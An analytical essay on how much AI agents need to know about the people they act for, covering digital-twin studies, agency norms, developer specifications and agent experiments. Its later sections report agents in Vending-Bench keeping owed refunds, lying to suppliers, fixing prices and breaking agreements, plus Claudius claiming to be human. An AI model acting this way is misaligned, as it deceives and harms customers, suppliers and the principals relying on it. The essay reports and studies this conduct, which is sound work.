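*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient's records contain relevant evidence, because doctors and relatives can read it themselves in context, and unhelpful if they don't, because the model can only invent something plausible. This is a good reason to show people the original messages along with any prediction, but evidence can also be too scattered for anyone to notice. Suppose fifteen independent remarks each multiply the odds that the woman would want to continue treatment by 1.3. No single remark would persuade her parents, but together they multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁵, or about 51. If the remarks all come from one bad week,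 they aren't independent and are much weaker evidence.

No one can check such a prediction with a patient who never recovers. Earp and colleagues would test their model by asking competent people about imagined situations, as the surrogate studies do. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 9 of 15 people revised at least one stated preference while training an AI agent to decide for them. A predictor that perfectly reproduced those nine people's original answers would have been out of date by the end of the session.

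### A thousand people and their copies

Survey researchers build *digital twins*, language models given enough information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, researchers often compare a twin's accuracy with how consistent the person is when asked the same questions again.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also played games with real money and answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, they answered the main questions again. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the first version of the study found that AI simulations based on the interviews matched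 participants' General Social Survey answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for simulations based only on demographics.

A revised version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and adds a comparison with simply picking the most common answer:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | As a share of the person's own consistency |
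|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 75% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The right-hand column makes a twin look better than it is, because anyone could score 75% without knowing anything about the participant. A fairer measure starts from the score for guessing the most common answer, which is 20.2 percentage points below people's own consistency. Demographics closed 1.1 points of that gap, the interview 10.1, and the interview and surveys together 13.5, or about two-thirds.

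The same model did much better with an interview, so the model wasn't the main problem. Training on other people's answers didn't replace the interview. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Without that training, the smaller model reached 69.0% with interviews and surveys. Interviews and surveys therefore added 13 points over demographics, and training on other people's answers added about 6.

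The extra information did not improve predictions about the games. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when participants played again. The twins were also too rational, and knowing more about the participants didn't correct this. An assistant with the same fault might expect the parents to take the highest offer for their house, when they would rather sell to the couple who loved the garden.

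### Five hundred answers that hardly helped

The results were more discouraging when researchers asked digital twins about new topics. The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. In its first test, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy of people's own second answers, but the researchers didn't compare the twins with anything simpler. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

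Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' scores for each outcome, which shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins that scored higher than other twins.

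| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Each person spent almost two and a half hours giving the full set of answers, but these didn't make the twins more accurate than demographic facts did by a statistically significant amount. The answers did help tell people apart, but the correlation was weak, at 0.197. Most of the twins' accuracy came from general knowledge of people, which wasn't especially good either, since the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 64% of the outcomes.

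Park and colleagues' results look much better than Peng's, partly because the two studies used different models, measures and questions. But Park's interviews also covered people's lives and their views on social issues, and the General Social Survey covers similar matters, even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng's participants had taken personality and reasoning tests, and then reacted to job adverts and news stories. This suggests that knowledge of a person helps most with questions close to what the person has already revealed. Park's interviews did not improve predictions about the games, which fits this explanation, though neither study tested it directly. If so, an assistant that has read every email about the family's move may still know little about how they would want to care for the grandmother.

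### Learning the dimensions first

An assistant can use general knowledge to learn which kinds of preference people have, and then find out where one person stands. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried this for assistants that offer help without being asked. They generated a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people, with GPT-4.1 writing the schedules, and recorded how these people reacted to offers of help. They then trained a small language model on the reactions, which they had sorted into five kinds of preference:

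- when the assistant may interrupt
- which tasks matter most
- how much it may do without asking
- how it should phrase things
- how its behaviour should change with the setting

After this general training, the assistant correctly chose whether to speak or stay silent 82% of the time, up from 14%. The original model was easy to beat, since a coin toss would have been right far more often. The assistant then adapted to each simulated user by adjusting the model's internal activity after a rejected offer or a poor rating. In situations that weren't in its training, this improved its timing by a further 10 percentage points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and users' ratings of its offers hardly changed.

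How well the general knowledge worked also depended on which model played the users. With GPT-4.1, which the researchers had also used to create the training data, the assistant's timing was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B. So the assistant had partly learned how GPT-4.1 portrays people. Training on more invented people stopped helping after the first hundred.

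The researchers also showed pairs of responses to 34 real people, who preferred the personalized assistant's response 62% of the time. These participants then used an assistant that stayed the same, one that adapted to their feedback, or one that adapted half the time. They rated the fully adaptive one highest for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but Xuan and colleagues say the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The participants' comments are more useful here because they show that people tended to care about the same things, such as timing and control, but wanted different amounts of them. For the family, the assistant could use a generic prior to choose what to ask about, such as commuting, schools and noise, but the parents would have to say how much each matters.

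### What norms settle

Human helpers also rely on norms about what a person in their position ought to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI's reward function to an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so courts, customs and shared ideas of decent behaviour fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it. An AI rewarded in the same way lacks this knowledge unless its designers supply it.

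Agency law has rules for combining general and particular knowledge. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent may do what it reasonably believes the principal wants at the time it acts. It must follow the principal's intended meaning of an instruction if it knows it, and otherwise should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances. The law on powers of attorney likewise puts a principal's known expectations before her best interest. So if the mother has told the assistant that "the good doctor" means her retired neighbour, it can't send for the best-qualified specialist in town instead.

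A norm can apply even when it doesn't match what most people want. Most employers might not mind if an assistant glanced at their private letters while looking for a bill, but a good assistant still wouldn't. Norms can also protect people other than the principal, which a better model of her wishes wouldn't do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and agreed on by the people they affect, not just satisfy preferences. For the mother's assistant, such standards might include keeping accounts, never borrowing her money and telling her daughter if she falls.

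Standards like these leave many questions unanswered. Two excellent bookkeepers could give a client opposite advice about buying a boat, even though everyone may agree on what separates a good bookkeeper from a bad one. People also haven't settled what they expect of an AI that runs someone's household, so an assistant may have to borrow standards meant for nurses, secretaries and trustees, which don't quite fit.

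Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, propose an assistant that generates rules for each user. They point out that people often accept default settings they don't like, and that constant questions make this worse. The assistant would predict a user's missing preferences from those of people whose known preferences are similar. Suppose preferences about sharing location data range from −1 to 1. If the three most similar users are at −0.9, −0.8 and −1, the average is −0.9, and the assistant would adopt a rule against sharing. If they are at −0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0, and it would adopt no rule. It would ask the user when the prediction was uncertain or the matter sensitive.

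Serramia and colleagues haven't tested the proposal. A rule made this way is a prediction about the user, and if it is wrong, the assistant can't defend itself by saying that any decent assistant would have done the same. This also applies to a patient preference predictor, which may be why the surrogates wanted to keep control of it.

### Which knowledge for which decision?

The mother's assistant can rely on general knowledge of people for choices nearly everyone would make, such as calling an ambulance, fixing a gas leak or keeping her warm. It should follow the norms of its role when handling her money and private papers, or when her interests conflict with her daughter's. These norms apply to any client, so it can follow them without knowing her well.

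When many people disagree, the assistant can still learn from general knowledge that a question is worth asking. If about half of people in the mother's condition would refuse resuscitation, the assistant should look for anything she said or wrote about it, and give her daughter both that evidence and the statistics. It shouldn't treat a slim majority as her decision. Knowing what 55% of families would do is also hardly any help to the family choosing between the grandmother's last year and the daughter's school place.

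To take account of a person's habits and attachments, an assistant must rely almost entirely on knowledge of that person. A physiotherapist may be free only on Thursdays, and most patients would gladly take the appointment. An assistant that knows the mother has lunch with her friends on Thursdays would ask for another day, or find out whether her friends could meet on Wednesdays.

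## What happens when people delegate to today's agents?

An assistant that moves the physiotherapist to another day so that the mother can keep her Thursday lunch is guessing what she wants, since she never asked for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build AI agents, have published documents on how much they want their models to guess. Both admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so it also matters what agents do when people give them real work.

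### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. When someone gives Claude a task, Anthropic wants it to pay attention to five things:

- *Immediate desires.* Claude should take a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, but someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want a different essay.
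- *Final goals.* A person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.
- *Background desiderata.* These are standards a person might not mention even when describing their goals, such as staying in the programming language they already use.
- *Autonomy.* Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but it should then try to fix it that way.
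- *Wellbeing.* Claude should consider the user's long-term flourishing. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress.

Immediate desires and background desiderata are both local preferences. Final goals, like the chess player's wish to win, are a level or two above these. Wellbeing is the highest level, but Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to work out each user's own idea of a good life. It suggests drawing on what people have long understood about being good company, such as that flattery and manipulation do damage and that honesty shows care. This is mostly knowledge about people in general. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

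OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells the company's models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. By default, they should assume that a user's goals are those of an "average, reasonable human being", so the generic prior is official policy. A model can consider a user's long-term goals when giving advice, but it mustn't pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say, but it must never decide by itself to message the colleague.

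For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and assistant about which subgoals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London with meetings near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, three nights in a nearby hotel, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that sounds right. OpenAI wants the scope to settle the uncertainties about the user's goals and values that matter most without troubling them about the rest, which in effect applies Howard's value of information.

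The assistant also needs to know less about the user if its actions are easy to undo. When a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, OpenAI would like it to offer to archive them instead. It then doesn't have to know in advance which emails the user would miss.

The assistant must keep to the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. Under this rule, knowing someone better doesn't give an assistant more authority. If the mother's assistant became certain that she would be happier in a ground-floor flat, it could recommend the flat to her daughter but not buy it. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but its description of the changes in *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention scope.

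Both companies therefore want their models to know a user's local preferences and rough background, which is more than the task itself but much less than a complete account of the person's values. Neither company expects its models to rank unfamiliar futures for a user. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment about the person, while OpenAI relies more on agreement with the user beforehand.

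### Forty-five seconds at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that its customers had built on Claude. One measure was how long Claude Code worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though this threshold later fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

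The median is 45 seconds, so most of this work has a shorter task horizon than booking the Tuesday meeting, even if the program takes months to write. Users also have many chances to correct the agent. Anthropic later reported that they spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they get used to it. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Approving every action beforehand leaves little reason to interrupt, so users who stop doing that have to watch for mistakes instead. Anthropic adds that Claude Code's default settings require approval, and that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

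Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging after the controlled tests, in which some models seldom asked. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

The reasons that Anthropic found for these stops are more informative about what the agent was missing:

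| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain something technical | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
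| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A third of Claude's stops were for test results, diagnostic information or access, which knowing the user's values would not have supplied. Stops to ask the user to choose between approaches are more likely to involve preferences, such as whether someone wants a quick repair or a thorough one, but these are still preferences about the task. None of the common reasons concerns what the user wants from life. However, Claude sorted the reasons itself, and the list covers only the common ones.

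Programming is also unusually easy to delegate, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the family can't test a neighbourhood before living in it. Software accounted for nearly half of the *tool calls* made by Anthropic's customers' agents. Tool calls are single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and only 0.8% of those actions looked irreversible.

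People were also less involved when agents had more to decide. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent evidently needed less correction, perhaps because it understood its users better, or perhaps just because it had become a better programmer.

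### Ten minutes of questions and then no contact

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with one another on Slack, and couldn't consult anyone once they had started.

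They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People's ratings of the deals stayed around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

Ten minutes was enough for this market, but mistakes there were unlikely to matter much. The median price was $12, the other traders were colleagues, and everyone had volunteered. Prices also gave the agents much of the information they needed. An agent that knows someone will accept $10 for a lamp doesn't need to know why they want to get rid of it.

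The employees didn't know that Anthropic was also using the experiment to compare two models. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and used only one for the real exchange. In two of the copies, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. It sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

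Both models worked from the same interviews, so the difference came from skill, not from knowing the person they represented better. Instructions about tactics mattered less than the choice of model. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On average, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agents knew enough about them. If people can't tell when a weaker agent has got them a worse price, they may also fail to notice when an agent has missed a better deal because it didn't know them well.

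Some of the deals were odd. One man's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. During a long negotiation over a day out with an employee's dog, another agent apologized for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent had slipped into the role of a person chatting online.

### Agents with one stated goal

The agents in Project Deal at least had an interview to go by. In another experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Under the instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and had a rough limit on the size of its orders.

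Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In its review of the first run, Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. The Decoder reports that newer models, better tools and more bureaucracy later made the shop profitable, but customers could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal mistakes.

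Claudius was too soft on its customers, but later models in Andon Labs' simulations have had the opposite fault. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with some suppliers who work against it. It starts with $500, and according to the Japanese site TechFeed, only its final bank balance counts. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the agent is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

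Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,018, compared with the previous record of $5,478. But it and several later models got their results partly by doing things that almost any shop owner would object to. The instruction didn't mention any of these preferences:

- *Pay customers what you owe them.* Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and, after thinking it over, kept the money, according to Inc. Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, as reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.
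- *Don't lie to suppliers.* Opus 4.6 lied to them about exclusivity, and Opus 5 made up rival bids. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 doing much the same.
- *Don't fix prices.* Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all formed cartels, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and had dropped the other tactics, but in other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
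- *Don't prey on weaker traders.* Opus 4.6 took advantage of a rival in a desperate situation. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.
- *Keep your agreements.* Opus 5 broke 11 of them, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Some were agreements to fix prices, so customers would have gained when it broke them.

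OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved badly in that contest, persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercutting them.

According to TechFeed, Opus 5's record average of about $11,182 comes from five runs on its own, though some reports give the impression that it earned the money by cheating these rivals. In the July contest it came second, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. The record therefore doesn't show that breaking agreements with competitors is profitable.

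A bank balance leaves out almost everything a decent owner cares about, so an agent that tries hard to maximize it will tend to sacrifice the rest, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest. But the theorem describes a robot that has no information about what the proxy omits, while these agents had been trained on a lot of text about lying and price-fixing.

### What was the agent missing?

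An agent that lets its principal down may not have known what she values, or it may have lacked an ordinary fact about the situation. It may also have had all the information it needed and done something else. The published failures sort roughly like this:

| What happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An agent bought a snowboard its principal already owned | It lacked a local fact |
| Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss | It lacked a local fact if it hadn't checked the cost; otherwise it knew and didn't comply |
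| An agent apologized for being busy moving house | Unclear |
| Opus 4.6 kept a refund it had offered | It knew and didn't comply |
| Several models lied to suppliers or fixed prices | They knew and didn't comply |

The agent that bought the snowboard had judged its user's taste almost perfectly. Hearing why he loves the mountains wouldn't have helped it, but asking what equipment he already had would have prevented the purchase. The tungsten cubes didn't involve an unstated value either, because profit was the one thing the instructions had asked for.

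In the simulated businesses, knowing more about the owner's values wouldn't have helped, since the agents already had enough information to see that an owner might object. The best evidence is what the models wrote while they worked. Fable 5 described its plan for the competitor as "locking him into a dependent relationship", and Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 to show that it knew it was fixing prices.

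Someone could reply that the models violated nobody's preferences. They were told to do whatever it takes, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew they were in a simulation. Bankrupting someone in a game doesn't betray them. If the models took the task for a game, they had perhaps misjudged a local fact, whether their actions counted. This is a fair reason not to use the results to predict how the same models would run a real shop.

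It is less convincing as a defence. OpenAI tells its models to act as though their side effects are real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when they are probably in a test. An owner who says "do whatever it takes" is usually asking for effort, not permission to cheat her customers. Reading the phrase as permission is the kind of excessive literalness Anthropic asks Claude to avoid.

None of the published failures clearly happened because an agent didn't know what its principal valued. The closest is Claudius's generosity, since its instructions didn't specify how much profit the owners would give up to keep their customers happy. In Project Deal, people could settle that kind of question in their interviews. One participant told Claude that he was trading with his coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Without that remark, his agent might have got him a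 few more dollars but given him a reputation he didn't want.

### The failures nobody notices

Agents may lack knowledge of people's values more often than we would infer from interruptions and complaints, which reveal only the mistakes that people recognize. When an agent cheats a supplier or buys a second snowboard, somebody notices. But when it books a hotel that would suit most travellers and not this one, she may never hear about the place she would have loved. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice even differences in price.

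These experiments also weren't designed to find out how much an agent needs to know. Anthropic varied the model and kept the interviews the same. To test this, it could have given half its volunteers a ten-minute interview and the other half an hour-long one, and compared the results. Vending-Bench has no owner whose particular tastes an agent could learn. Claude Code users who let the agent run for longer also differ in experience and choose different tasks, so their results can't show whether longer tasks require more knowledge of the user.

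The people in these studies also handed over far less than ten years of their life. Those in Anthropic's data could nearly always stop the agent, and few of its actions were permanent. The volunteers in Project Deal couldn't stop it, but they were selling things they no longer wanted, and the worst outcome any of them reported to Anthropic's researchers was ending up with an extra snowboard.
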